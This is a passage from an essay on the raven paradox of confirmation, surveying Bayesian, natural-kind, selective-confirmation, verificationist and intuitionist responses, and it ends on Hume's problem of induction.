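| Predicts rain, and it rains | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Predicts no rain, and it stays dry | 81 | 85.5 | 1.06 |

Both results support the claim that the forecaster has skill. The correct rainy forecast supports it more because P is rarer than "not Q". The corresponding condition for H is that ravens are rarer than non-black things. As in the standard Bayesian solution, this calculation assumes that the frequencies of P and Q do not depend on which hypothesis is true.

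In their 2007 paper, McKenzie and Mikkelsen applied this idea to judgements about whether two things go together, such as a treatment and a recovery. Earlier studies had found that people give most weight to cases in which both are present and least to cases in which both are absent. Many psychologists called this a bias, because the usual statistical measure treats the two kinds of case as equally important. In two experiments, McKenzie and Mikkelsen found that people gave more weight to joint absence when it was clear that absence was rare. They claimed that people respond to rarity in roughly the right way, not that people are perfect Bayesians.

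McKenzie also reports a 2001 study with several colleagues in which people tended to phrase conditional hypotheses in terms of rare events. This may be why people favour the observation a hypothesis mentions when they have no other information, since that observation is usually rare.

These results are evidence against Whiteley's claim that instances of the contrapositive never support a hypothesis, at least as a description of what people believe. They also fit the Bayesian view that the fire truck seems worthless as evidence because non-black things are so common. If people judge ravens as they judged the familiar hypotheses, they should rate a black raven above a fire truck even when the hypothesis is worded as "everything non-black is a non-raven". This is compatible with Peden's point that people readily accept the truck as evidence for that sentence, since they can do so and still consider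 it weaker evidence than the raven.

But the experiments compared two observations, and a person who ranks the raven above the truck may think that the truck gives a tiny amount of support or none. A ranking therefore cannot show that people mistake a tiny amount for none, as the Bayesian explanation requires. Rarity is also hard to separate from the difference between natural kinds and other classes, on which Quine relied. McKenzie notes that when only one of two opposite classes has a simple name, that class is nearly always the smaller one, as with red things and non-red things. People who seem to favour rare events may partly be favouring classes whose members resemble one another.

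### Causes and correctness

Even a full explanation of what causes the intuition would not show whether it is correct. *Hempel meets wason* (1994), by the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone, compares the adverse reaction to the ravens with people's usual choices in the selection task, which he says are universally regarded as incorrect. If both come from the same habit, Hempel's opponents might seem to be making a well-known mistake, but Oaksford and Chater's analysis, published the same year, treats that habit as sensible.

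The selection task also cannot show whether the truck is irrelevant, as Karmon thinks, or supports H very slightly, as the Bayesians think, because nobody can feel a difference that small. A survey could show whether people assume that the number of non-black things is independent of H, but it could not answer Vranas's question of whether reasonable people must assume it.

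## Can the paradox be blocked by weakening one of its assumptions?

If a red fire truck has no bearing on the colour of ravens, at least one of the derivation's assumptions must be false, because the derivation is valid. Some philosophers restrict Nicod's condition, so that the truck does not support "everything non-black is a non-raven". Others give up the equivalence condition, so that the truck can support that sentence without supporting H. Both changes also affect cases unrelated to fire trucks.

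### Natural kinds

In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine restricted Nicod's condition by proposing that instances support a universal hypothesis only if both properties in the hypothesis mark out natural kinds. Fitelson explains that Quine accepted both classical logic and the equivalence condition, so he could reject only the first step of the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Gold and electrons are typical examples.

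Quine made the point using Goodman's term "projectible", which applies to properties whose observed cases support claims about unobserved cases. As Boyce reports in *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes*, Quine held that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not. He thought that if a property is projectible, its absence never is. Ravens resemble one another in many ways, but non-ravens include fire trucks, sonnets and Neptune. On this view, the truck doesn't support "everything non-black is a non-raven", so it doesn't support H by way of that equivalent claim.

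The restriction also blocks another argument for the paradoxical conclusion. Hempel and Goodman had argued that a non-raven supports "everything is a non-raven", and therefore supports H, which follows from it. Quine denied the first step, because "non-raven" does not mark out a kind.

Quine's restriction faces the problem that some generalisations involving classes as varied as the non-ravens do seem to gain support from their instances. Rinard's example is "all ravens are non-white". Non-white things have little in common, so on Quine's view a non-white raven does not support this hypothesis as an instance of it. He could reply that black ravens support "all ravens are black", which implies that no raven is white. But if ravens came in black, brown and grey, a thousand ravens of these colours would be good evidence that all ravens are non-white, even though "all ravens are black" would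 be false.

Quine could require only the first property in a generalization to mark out a kind. "All ravens are non-white" would then gain support from non-white ravens, and "everything non-black is a non-raven" would still gain none from fire trucks. But he would still need some restriction on the second property to exclude Goodman's artificial colour "grue".

Quine's own doubts about natural kinds cause a further problem. Boyce notes that Quine thought the notion scientifically dubious until a science explains what the resemblance between members of a kind consists in, and superfluous after that. Quine was especially doubtful that colours mark out kinds. If "black" does not mark out a kind, his restricted condition no longer implies that a black raven supports H.

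Maher's proof works with natural kinds alone, so, as Fitelson notes, it refutes Quine's claim that instances of natural kinds always give support. It does not refute his claim that non-black non-ravens give no support, which is what blocks the paradox.

Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's test counts against Quine's view that non-black non-ravens are worthless as evidence. In the earlier world of 20 objects, picking a non-black thing and finding that it was not a raven gave a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of H. Someone who examined every non-black thing and found no raven would have proved H from such cases alone.

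Rinard restricts Nicod's condition to cases where we know only that someone picked an object at random from the Fs. Finding that it is G then supports "all Fs are G". It follows that a non-raven picked from the non-black things supports "all ravens are black". Rinard finds nothing paradoxical in this, because the hypothesis predicted the result and the object might have been a raven. Her condition does not cover an object picked at random from everything there is. For that case, the standard Bayesian solution implies that a fire truck gives the hypothesis slight support, and Rinard offers a different solution.

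### Rinard's solution

The standard solution assumes that neither the number of ravens nor the number of non-black things depends on H. Rinard keeps the assumption about ravens but drops the one about non-black things, because of how we would estimate these numbers.

We might estimate how many black things there are by going through the kinds of thing that can be black, such as chairs, mushrooms and ravens, and asking how many of each are black. If we then learned H, we would raise our estimate slightly, because every raven would now count towards the total. But it would be very odd to estimate the number of ravens by asking how many black things there are and what share of them are ravens, and then doing the same for white things, red things and so on. So our beliefs about the number of black things, unlike our beliefs about the number of ravens, depend partly on our beliefs about the colour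 of ravens. Rinard compares this dependence to the way a belief about the temperature depends on a belief about what the thermometer reads.

Rinard traces the difference to "raven" being more natural than "black". Quine divided properties into those that are natural enough and those that are not, whereas Rinard only compares the two properties in a hypothesis. Her account can therefore allow that non-white ravens support "all ravens are non-white", since "raven" is also more natural than "non-white".

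To derive the likelihood ratios, suppose that someone draws an object at random. If they knew that 990 of 10,000 things were black non-ravens, they would give a probability of 990/10,000 to drawing one. If they did not know the numbers, they would average such fractions over all the numbers they thought possible, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Rinard assumes that learning H would not change the weights for the number of ravens, of black non-ravens or of non-black non-ravens, or for the total number of things. The averages therefore stay the same too:

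- P(black non-raven given H) = P(black non-raven)
- P(non-black non-raven given H) = P(non-black non-raven)
- P(raven given H) = P(raven)

An observation that is exactly as probable given H as it was before must also be that probable if H is false. Black non-ravens and non-black non-ravens therefore both have a likelihood ratio of 1. Ravens as a whole are no more probable given H, but if H is true, none of them is non-black. The whole probability of drawing a non-black raven therefore moves to black ravens:

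P(black raven given H) = P(black raven) + P(non-black raven).

This is greater than P(black raven) as long as we thought a non-black raven possible, so a black raven supports H.

The next table applies her assumptions to the earlier world of 10,000 objects, in which half of the ten ravens are black if H is false.

| Object drawn | Number if H is true | Number if H is false | Rinard's likelihood ratio | Standard likelihood ratio |
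|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-black non-raven | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 1.00056 |
| Black non-raven | 990 | 990 | 1 | 0.995 |

This removes both the fire truck's slight support for H and the lump of coal's slight weight against it. It also avoids Karmon's problem of adding up the non-black non-ravens, since objects with a likelihood ratio of 1 give no support however many there are. The black raven remains better evidence than the truck, as Fitelson and Hawthorne's theorem requires. Rinard accepts their theorem but points out that the comparison alone cannot explain why the truck seems neutral, since it could hold even if both objects strongly supported H.

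Her argument also gives a reason to think that non-black non-ravens are irrelevant to H, a claim Vranas said Maher had merely assumed. Learning the colour of ravens should not change anyone's estimate of how many shoes or mushrooms are black.

The equivalence condition still holds on her solution, because the likelihood ratios depend only on the numbers of objects, not on how the hypothesis is worded. But an object with both properties need not support a generalisation whose first property is the less natural one. Suppose a cage holds ten rabbits, five of them white, and ten guinea pigs. The hypothesis is that all the white animals in the cage are rabbits, and if it is false, five of the guinea pigs are white. The probability of drawing a white rabbit is 5/20 either way, so drawing one does not support the hypothesis. The probability of drawing a non-white guinea pig is 10/20 if the hypothesis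 is true and 5/20 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. This seems right, since only the guinea pigs' colour is in question.

### Does naturalness explain the result?

Rinard describes a case in which her solution does not apply. Suppose we know that all the ravens in the temperate zones are black. We also know of a population of white birds in the Arctic, but not whether they are ravens or crows, and there are no other possible ravens. Suppose the world contains ten black ravens, five Arctic birds, 9,000 other non-black non-ravens and 985 black non-ravens. If H is true, the Arctic birds are crows, and if it is false, they are ravens. There are ten black ravens in either case, so drawing one at random does not support H. There are 9,005 non-black non-ravens if H is true and 9,000 if it is false, so drawing one supports H slightly.

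"Raven" is just as natural in this case, but the verdicts are reversed. Rinard replies that special knowledge can break the link between naturalness and our beliefs about numbers, but that our actual knowledge does not. So the likelihood ratios come directly from our beliefs about numbers, and naturalness matters only because it explains why we have those beliefs.

Good's child, who sees a white crow and concludes that ravens might be white too, is a harder case for Rinard's assumptions. Her examples of non-ravens are things like shoes, chairs and mushrooms, whose colours plainly have nothing to do with ravens. Crows are close relatives of ravens, so the colours of the two species may well go together. Suppose we expect one white crow in the world if H is true and two if it is false. A white crow then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it counts against H. So Rinard's assumptions about non-ravens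 are too broad. They are very plausible for fire trucks, and a narrower version would still make the truck irrelevant, but it would have to distinguish crows from trucks, and the comparison between "raven" and "black" gives no way to do that.

Naturalness may also be too close to what it should explain. Valero's *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* argues that a kind's naturalness is just its degree of projectibility. On that view, calling ravens a more natural kind than black things means that observed ravens are a better guide to other ravens than observed black things are to other black things. That may well be true, but it would explain one fact about evidential support by citing another.

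Karmon agrees with Rinard that the truck's support must be zero, but sees "nothing particularly Bayesian" in her solution, because it relies on considerations about kinds rather than statistics. This description is fair, but it doesn't refute her solution. Probability theory cannot tell us whether the number of black shoes depends on the colour of ravens, and the standard solution also takes such judgements from elsewhere. The more serious question is whether Rinard's judgement is right, and her argument from counting supports it more convincingly than her appeal to naturalness. The colour of ravens affects how many black things there are, but not what colour people paint fire trucks, and one can accept this without ranking the two kinds by naturalness.

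### Hempel's defence of the equivalence condition

The other way to keep the truck irrelevant is to let it support "everything non-black is a non-raven" but not H. Hempel thought this absurd, because whether data support a hypothesis would then depend on which of its equivalent wordings someone had in mind. He gave more weight to his argument that scientists deduce predictions from whichever equivalent wording is most convenient.

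Someone who equates support with a rise in probability cannot give up the equivalence condition. Logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, so they have the same probability before and after any observation. An observation that raises the probability of one therefore raises that of the other by the same amount.

### Selective confirmation

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler developed such a notion in 1963 from remarks of Goodman's, and the two defended it together in 1972. They began by noting that, under Hempel's satisfaction criterion, a fire truck confirms both "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are non-black", whereas a black raven refutes the second. These hypotheses are contraries in the sense that they cannot both be true if there are any ravens.

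Evidence selectively confirms a hypothesis if it satisfies the hypothesis and violates its contrary. The contrary of "everything non-black is a non-raven" is "everything non-black is a raven". The table shows whether each of the four kinds of object satisfies the sentences in both pairs. Black objects automatically satisfy both sentences about non-black things, and non-ravens automatically satisfy both sentences about ravens.

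| Object | "All ravens are black" | "All ravens are non-black" | "Everything non-black is a non-raven" | "Everything non-black is a raven" | Selectively confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | satisfies | violates | satisfies | satisfies | H |
| Non-black raven | violates | satisfies | violates | satisfies | neither H nor its contrapositive |
| Lump of coal | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | neither H nor its contrapositive |
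| Red fire truck | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | violates | the contrapositive |

H and its contrapositive are equivalent, but their contraries are not. A single black raven refutes "all ravens are non-black", and a single red fire truck refutes "everything non-black is a raven". Selective confirmation therefore violates the equivalence condition, and it gives the same results as Nicod's criterion in its original, stronger form. It also fits Scheffler's observation that people object to the truck as evidence for H but not for its contrapositive.

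Selective confirmation handles odder wordings of H less well. H is also equivalent to "everything is either a non-raven or black", whose contrary is "everything is a non-black raven". Coal, fire trucks and black ravens all violate this contrary, so they all selectively confirm H in this wording. To keep fire trucks irrelevant, we would need a reason to judge H only in its usual wording.

Hempel's argument from prediction raises the same difficulty. Suppose a chemist has burned many sodium salts, all with a yellow flame, and now wants to conclude that a powder with a colourless flame contains no sodium salt. The burned salts selectively confirm "all sodium salts burn yellow" but not "whatever does not burn yellow is not a sodium salt". The second sentence follows from the first, so the chemist can rely on it if support passes to whatever follows from a supported sentence. But then the fire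 truck supports H, because it supports the contrapositive, from which H follows. If support does not pass on in this way, the chemist's evidence does not justify the conclusion about the powder.

A defender could hold that whatever supports H also supports its contrapositive, but not the other way round. They would need a reason to favour H, such as Quine's point that ravens form a natural kind and non-black things do not. That reason, rather than the contraries, would then block the paradox.

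Boyce also objects that selective confirmation cannot account for evidence that comes from similar things. Suppose we know almost nothing about the colour of ravens, and all the birds we have seen on an island are brown birds of many species, none of them ravens. These birds seem to be some evidence that any ravens on the island are brown, and no evidence that they are black. But a brown bird that is not a raven satisfies both "all ravens here are brown" and "all ravens here are black", as well as the contraries of both, so it selectively confirms neither. Good's white crow is neutral under selective confirmation for the same reason.

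Selective confirmation also ignores background knowledge about numbers. In Good's example of the two worlds, a black raven is evidence against H, yet it selectively confirms H because it satisfies H and violates the contrary. Selective confirmation only identifies observations that favour one of two hypotheses, "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are non-black", over the other. Finding out whether *some* ravens are non-black requires more information.

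Vincent (1975) chose the contrary differently and distinguished his version from Scheffler and Goodman's. On his version, evidence must confirm a hypothesis and disconfirm every hypothesis that is contrary to it relative to that evidence. One can also use selective confirmation and still keep the equivalence condition for ordinary support. The fire truck then confirms H in the ordinary sense, and people think it irrelevant because they have the selective sense in mind. This explains the intuition but accepts the paradoxical conclusion.

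### Later denials

Fitelson lists two later responses to the paradox that reject the equivalence condition, one by Richard Sylvan and Robert Nola in 1991 and one by Ken Gemes in 1999. More recently, Lu (2016) sided with Scheffler and Goodman in rejecting the condition as part of a theory of information, in *Semantic Information Measure with Two Types of Probability for Falsification and Confirmation*. Lu (2020) then applied a measure called c* to the ravens in *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning*. The measure is the number of cases that fit a rule minus the number of counterexamples, divided by the larger of the two numbers.

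Black ravens fit the rule "if something is a raven, it is black", while non-black things that aren't ravens, such as red fire trucks, fit the rule "if something is non-black, it is not a raven". Both rules have the same counterexamples, non-black ravens. In the earlier valley with 990 black ravens, ten non-black ones and one other non-black thing, the rule about ravens scores (990 − 10)/990, or about 0.99, and the rule about non-black things scores (1 − 10)/10, or −0.9. Adding a thousand red fire trucks raises the second score to about 0.99 and leaves the first unchanged. Lu found that other measures can also score the two rules differently, but that extra non-black non-ravens still raise both scores.

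So c* makes the trucks irrelevant to the rule about ravens, but it measures how reliable a rule has been, not how well the evidence supports a universal hypothesis. With no counterexamples, the score is 1 after one black raven and still 1 after a million, although a million are much better evidence for H. The rules "ravens are usually black" and "non-black things are usually not ravens" can differ in reliability only when there are exceptions, and H allows none. These rules are not equivalent, so giving them different scores does not violate the equivalence condition. The measure could violate it only when used to score H and its contrapositive, and both score 1 if neither has a counterexample and each has at least one case that fits.

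### The price of each proposal

| Proposal | Assumption dropped | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Quine: instances support only hypotheses about natural kinds | Nicod's condition for all other properties | Non-white ravens do not support "all ravens are non-white" as instances of it, and it is doubtful whether colours are natural kinds |
| Rinard's restricted condition: an F supports "all F are G" if someone picked it at random from the F and it is G | Nicod's condition for objects found in other ways | It gives no verdict on objects picked from everything there is |
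| Rinard's solution: the colours of non-ravens are independent of H | Nicod's condition for most non-black non-ravens | The independence fails for close relatives of ravens, and naturalness may not explain it |
| Scheffler and Goodman: evidence must also violate the contrary | The equivalence condition | Support depends on wording and cannot pass freely from a hypothesis to what follows from it |
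| Lu: score a rule by the cases that fit it and its counterexamples | The equivalence condition | One black raven gives H the same score as a million |

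## How did verificationists treat universal hypotheses?

Quine, Rinard, Scheffler and Goodman all took H to be a statement and asked what supports it. In the 1920s and 1930s, some verificationists doubted that it was a statement at all. They held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if experience could settle whether it is true, or at least bear on whether it is. The best-known verificationists belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick that included Carnap. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, traced the principle to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The original principle was that a sentence is meaningful if and only if someone could verify it, and that its meaning is the method of verifying it.

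Verificationists used the principle to attack metaphysics. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer applied it to a remark by the idealist philosopher F. H. Bradley that the Absolute, meaning reality as a whole, enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would show whether this was true, so he concluded that the remark was meaningless. He counted "There are mountains on the far side of the moon" as meaningful, although no rocket could yet take anyone there to check, because people knew what observations would settle the matter.

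Taken strictly, the principle also makes H and the laws of physics meaningless, since no finite set of observations can verify them. If a sentence instead had to be refutable, H would pass, since one non-black raven refutes it, but "there is a white raven" would fail, since no finite search can refute it. Accepting sentences that observation could either verify or refute allows both, but still excludes sentences that combine "every" with "some", as the University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011) explains. "Every substance is soluble in some solvent" is an example. Verificationists therefore needed a different account of universal hypotheses.

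### Laws as rules

Schlick kept the strict verification principle and gave up the idea that laws are statements. The second part of Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* quotes Schlick's 1931 paper on causality, where he argued that a genuine assertion must be open to definitive verification and that no law of nature is. He concluded that a law, though it looks like an assertion, is an instruction for forming assertions, such as predictions about the next case. He credited the idea to Wittgenstein.

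The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached a similar view in 1929 through different reasoning. He had once taken "all men are mortal" to be an endless conjunction: this man is mortal, and that man is mortal, and so on. He later objected that nobody can write out such a conjunction or use it as one. In *General Propositions and Causality* he treated laws as rules for judging, of the form "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G".

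On this view, a rule is neither true nor false, so it has no probability for evidence to raise. The equivalence condition does not apply to it either, because only statements can be logically equivalent. *Popperians Bayesians and Ramseyians* applies this view to swans. The rule gives us a prediction about the swan in front of us, and if that swan is white, the prediction is correct and we believe the next one more strongly. Repeated failures reduce trust in the rule until people replace it.

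For ravens, the rule is "if you meet a raven, expect it to be black". A black raven counts as a success for this rule, but the rule doesn't apply to a red fire truck. A different rule applies to the truck, "if you meet something non-black, expect it not to be a raven", and it has a separate record of success. This application to ravens is a reconstruction, because Ramsey died in 1930 and Schlick in 1936, before anyone had published the paradox.

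In *Ravens and Strawberries*, Sisti (2024) gives a similar reconstruction based on an example from Ramsey. Ramsey imagined people who never eat strawberries because they believe strawberries would make them ill. He thought their mistake was to adopt a rule without testing it. Sisti replaces the people with perfectly logical ravens who accept both Nicod's condition and the equivalence condition. The ravens have eaten harmless things that were not strawberries, so by Nicod's condition their meals support "whatever is not poisonous is not a strawberry". By the equivalence condition, they conclude that their meals also support "all strawberries are poisonous", though no raven has ever tasted one. Sisti blames the equivalence condition, because it lets the ravens transfer support from a generalisation they have tested to one they have not.

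The story is weaker evidence against the condition than it appears. The ravens ate only things that were not strawberries, so none of their meals could have been a harmless strawberry. This is like drawing a non-raven and then looking at its colour, which gave a likelihood ratio of 1 in the world of 20 objects. Their meals are therefore no evidence for either wording. If they had picked at random from a list of all harmless foods and kept finding no strawberries, they would have had evidence that strawberries are poisonous, without tasting any.

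Ramsey also denied that a conditional always means the same as its contrapositive. Someone may say "if he came, he would anyhow have gone away by now", but nobody would replace this with "if he were still here, he would not have come". Sisti uses this point to propose a less drastic solution than Ramsey's, on which laws remain true or false but need not be equivalent to their contrapositives. The solution relies on the accounts of conditionals by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On these accounts, roughly, "if p, then q" is true if, among the possible situations where p holds, q holds in those most like the actual one.

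On this account, contraposition could fail for an ordinary black raven. "If this bird is a raven, it is black" is true of it. But "If this bird were not black, it would not be a raven" seems false, because the smallest change that would make the bird non-black would make it an albino raven. Sisti acknowledges the drawback that other familiar inferences fail too, including the step from "if p, then q" and "if q, then r" to "if p, then r".

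### Do scientists treat laws as rules?

Carnap objected that the rule view does not fit what physicists do. They join laws to other sentences with "and", "or" and "if", and so handle them "like sentences, not like rules". An ornithologist might say, "If all ravens are black, this white feather did not come from a raven." An instruction cannot stand in the "if" part of that sentence. Carnap offered this as a reason to choose a language in which laws are sentences, not as a proof that Schlick was wrong. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* he likewise allowed both kinds of language, but thought the one with laws as sentences much simpler and closer to scientific usage.

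The rule view also has trouble with denial. One albino raven verifies "some raven is not black", so this counts as a statement even on the strict principle. But anyone who denies that all ravens are black is asserting this. Schlick would have to say that the denial of this genuine statement is not itself a statement. He would also have to say that the albino refutes nothing and only gives people a reason to stop using a rule.

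Disagreement is less of a problem. *Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) points out that a person who regards every F as a G and a person who regards every F as a non-G can disagree, because the next F may prove one of them right. That answer depends on someone meeting an F. If a species died out before anyone saw its plumage, two people with opposite rules about its colour would have no prediction to test, but they would still seem to disagree about the birds.

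Carnap described another way to keep the strict principle, one he had once followed himself, which treats a law as a report of the cases observed so far. "All ravens are black" then means that every raven observed so far was black, which people can verify. If the report covers every observed object, it includes the clause "if the fire truck is a raven, it is black", and looking at the truck helps to verify it just as looking at a raven does. If it covers only ravens, the truck is irrelevant, but the report then does not cover the next raven, which is what people want a law for. Carnap gave up this reading, partly because scientists do not treat laws as reports.

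### Support in place of verification

Ayer rejected the idea that laws are an important kind of nonsense, because he thought the word "important" hedged the paradox without removing it. The strict principle, which required conclusive verification, also made statements about the distant past meaningless, since they can never be more than highly probable. He therefore distinguished strong verification, which establishes a statement conclusively, from weak verification, which makes it probable, and he required only the weak kind.

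Carnap also gave up the demand for complete verification. He argued that even "there is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endlessly many predictions about what further tests would show, so nobody can verify it completely, and a law differs from it only in degree. He replaced verification with gradually increasing confirmation, and his most liberal version of the principle required only that every sentence about the world be confirmable. H is meaningful on this version, although nobody could confirm it completely.

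The paradox arises within the verificationists' theory of meaning. Carnap represented a simple law as a sentence of the form "everything is M", where M may be a compound property, and said that confidence in the law grows as people find more things that are M and none that are not. "All ravens are black" has this form when worded as "everything is either black or a non-raven", so finding a red fire truck, which is a non-raven, should increase confidence in it. Carnap did not discuss ravens here, but his account leads to the conclusion Hempel later accepted.

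If a sentence has meaning whenever some possible observation would confirm it, then "all ravens express the Absolute" has meaning, although it is the kind of metaphysics that the verification principle was supposed to exclude. Under Hempel's satisfaction criterion, a report that a truck is not a raven confirms this sentence, just as it confirms that all ravens are white. The truck's support for "all ravens are black" doesn't create the same problem, because that hypothesis had meaning anyway.

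### Church's objection to Ayer

Ayer's own criterion had a parallel problem. He first proposed that a statement is meaningful if we can deduce some observation from it together with other premises, but not from those premises alone. This closely resembles the definition of confirmation as correct prediction. H meets the criterion, because H and "this is a raven" entail "this is black". But the philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every other statement meets it too. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "this is white", and neither does so alone.

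In the introduction to the 1946 edition of *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer conceded that his criterion gave meaning to any statement, and he restricted the other premises that could be used to derive observations from a statement. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it reports an observation, or if together with such reports it entails a further observation report that they do not entail alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if, together with other premises, it entails a directly verifiable statement that they do not entail alone. Each of these other premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable. A statement that is not true by definition is meaningful only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable.

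The American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in a review of *Language, Truth and Logic*, showed that this was still no restriction. His argument needs three observation reports, none of which entails another, such as "this is cold", "this is loud" and "this is red". Let S be any statement at all, for example "the Absolute is lazy". Church builds a compound sentence C:

*Either this is loud and not cold, or this is red and S is false.*

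The argument then has three steps, here in the form in which the University of Notre Dame presents it.

1. C and "this is cold" together entail "this is red", because the cold rules out the first half of C. "This is cold" does not entail it alone, so C is directly verifiable.
2. C and S together entail "this is loud", because S rules out the second half. If C does not entail this alone, S is indirectly verifiable, since C was a permitted premise.
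3. If C does entail "this is loud" alone, then so does its second half, "this is red and S is false". In that case the denial of S, together with "this is red", entails an observation that "this is red" does not entail. So the denial of S is directly verifiable.

So for any statement S, either S or its denial is verifiable. If a statement also has meaning whenever its denial does, then every statement has meaning. For a statement about the Absolute, the argument stops at the second step, because "this is red and the Absolute is not lazy" does not entail that anything is loud.

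Hempel had a similar but simpler objection. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so it passes Ayer's test. If a meaningful sentence must be true or false, this one is too. If it is true, the Absolute is lazy. If it is false and the thing is red, the Absolute is not lazy. Either way, "the Absolute is lazy" has a truth value, and therefore a meaning. The example resembles the sentence about the raven and Hooke's law, in which support for one half carried over to the other.

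In all these cases the nonsense is part of a compound sentence, and the rest of the compound supplies the link with observation. Carnap had a defence against this, since he also required each descriptive word to have some connection with possible observations. "Expresses the Absolute" has none, so "all ravens express the Absolute" is not a sentence of the language, and a truck cannot support it. But then the test of the vocabulary is enough to exclude the metaphysics, and there is no need to ask whether anything would support the sentence.

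A probabilistic criterion would do no better. To find out whether an observation raises the probability of a sentence, someone must first give the sentence a prior probability, which they cannot sensibly do unless they already understand it.

### Meaning as the method of verification

The original principle also equated the meaning of a sentence with the method of verifying it, which suggests another way out of the paradox. People check "all ravens are black" by finding ravens and looking at their colour, and "everything non-black is a non-raven" by gathering non-black things and seeing what they are. If the methods differ, so do the meanings, and a fire truck might support the second sentence without supporting the first. This too is a reconstruction, and it conflicts with Carnap's own use of the principle. He held that two sentences have the same meaning if we would have to take them as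 true under the same conditions, as we would with these two.

An albino raven shows why Carnap's version is better. Whether someone finds it by checking ravens or by checking white things, the same bird refutes both "All ravens are black" and "All non-black things are non-ravens." In a finite world, a complete list of objects that settled one sentence would also settle the other.

If meaning depended on the procedure, it would also vary too easily. Someone can find out whether a theatre is full by counting the people or by counting the empty seats, but "the theatre is full" does not have two meanings. The choice of procedure affects the strength of the evidence, but both procedures test the same claim.

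A defender could say that different things partly support H and its contrapositive, even though a non-black raven would refute both. Black ravens would support only H, and fire trucks only its contrapositive. But this answer assumes that the truck doesn't support H, which is the question in dispute. Ayer also rejected the idea that the evidence for a statement is part of its meaning. He wrote that blood on a man's coat may be evidence that he committed a murder, but it is no part of what "he committed a murder" means.

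### Truth as what can be established

The last response changes the logic. Intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics founded by L. E. J. Brouwer, holds that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, who was close to the movement, compared the bare claim that something exists to a report of hidden treasure that does not give its location. Michael Dummett's "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)" (1976) proposed extending this approach to language in general, so that understanding a statement means knowing what would establish it. The application to the ravens below is a reconstruction based on that idea.

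An intuitionist may assert "A or B" only if they have a way of establishing A or a way of establishing B. Establishing "not A" means showing that A leads to a contradiction. So, unlike in classical logic, showing that "not A" is impossible does not always establish A.

H still implies its contrapositive. Suppose all ravens are black and some object is not black. If it were a raven it would be black, which is a contradiction, so it is not a raven. In the other direction the argument stops short:

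1. Suppose that everything non-black is a non-raven.
2. Suppose also that some object is a raven and is not black. By the first supposition it is not a raven, which is a contradiction.
3. So no raven is non-black.

In classical logic, the contrapositive implies that every raven is black, because every raven is either black or not black. An intuitionist may not assume that a raven is one or the other without a way of finding out which. With R for "raven" and B for "black", the contrapositive is equivalent to ∀x(Rx → ¬¬Bx), while H is ∀x(Rx → Bx).

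Intuitionistic logic seems to give Scheffler and Goodman's defenders the reason they needed for support to pass from H to its contrapositive but not back, but it doesn't help with ravens, because people can usually find out whether a bird is black by looking at it. An inspected raven either is black and fits H, or is not black and contradicts the contrapositive. So anyone who accepts the contrapositive, and accepts that inspection decides the colour of every raven, must also accept H. Given that assumption about inspection, which everyone takes for granted, the two sentences are equivalent, and the fire truck that supports one supports the other.

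For an intuitionist, a hypothesis and its contrapositive may still not be equivalent when inspection cannot decide whether something has the property in question. One example is "every salt is soluble in some solvent". We establish that a salt is soluble by finding a solvent, and a failed search never settles whether one exists. Suppose we knew the contrapositive, that whatever is soluble in no solvent is not a salt. It would follow that no salt is insoluble in everything, but this would not tell us how to find a solvent for any particular salt, so an intuitionist could not conclude that every salt has one.

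Some ravens may be like the salts, since nobody can now check the colour of a raven that died in the Middle Ages without leaving a feather. Whether this reopens the gap depends on how broadly we interpret "can be established". Ayer counted the far side of the moon as observable in principle, and by the same standard the raven's colour was observable, because someone nearby at the time could have seen it.

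The oddity would remain even if "all ravens are black" were not equivalent to "everything non-black is a non-raven". The fire truck would still support the second sentence, which is equivalent to "no raven is non-black" in intuitionistic logic too. Most people who deny that a fire truck is evidence that all ravens are black would be just as unwilling to accept it as evidence that no raven is any other colour.

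## Is the paradox a consequence of the problem of induction?

Schlick held that laws are not statements, because no finite number of observations can verify them. That limitation is part of the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume posed in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). If the paradox of confirmation is a consequence of Hume's problem, we must solve that problem before we can settle what a red fire truck shows about ravens. Otherwise, the paradox could remain even after Hume's problem is solved.

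### Hume's argument

People who have found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Their experience covers only the loaves they ate, at the times they ate them, and Hume asked what reasoning leads from that experience to the claim that other bread will also nourish them.

Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning. One kind shows that the opposite of its conclusion is a contradiction, as proofs in geometry do. But there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course, and Hume could clearly imagine something that fell from the clouds, looked like snow and tasted of salt. The other kind relies on experience. Hume argued that all such reasoning already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so arguing that it will because it always has is "going in a circle". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.

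Hume did not want people to stop learning from experience. He thought that custom, or habit, rather than argument, leads the mind from flame to heat. Others have found this hard to accept. Henderson quotes Bertrand Russell's view that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

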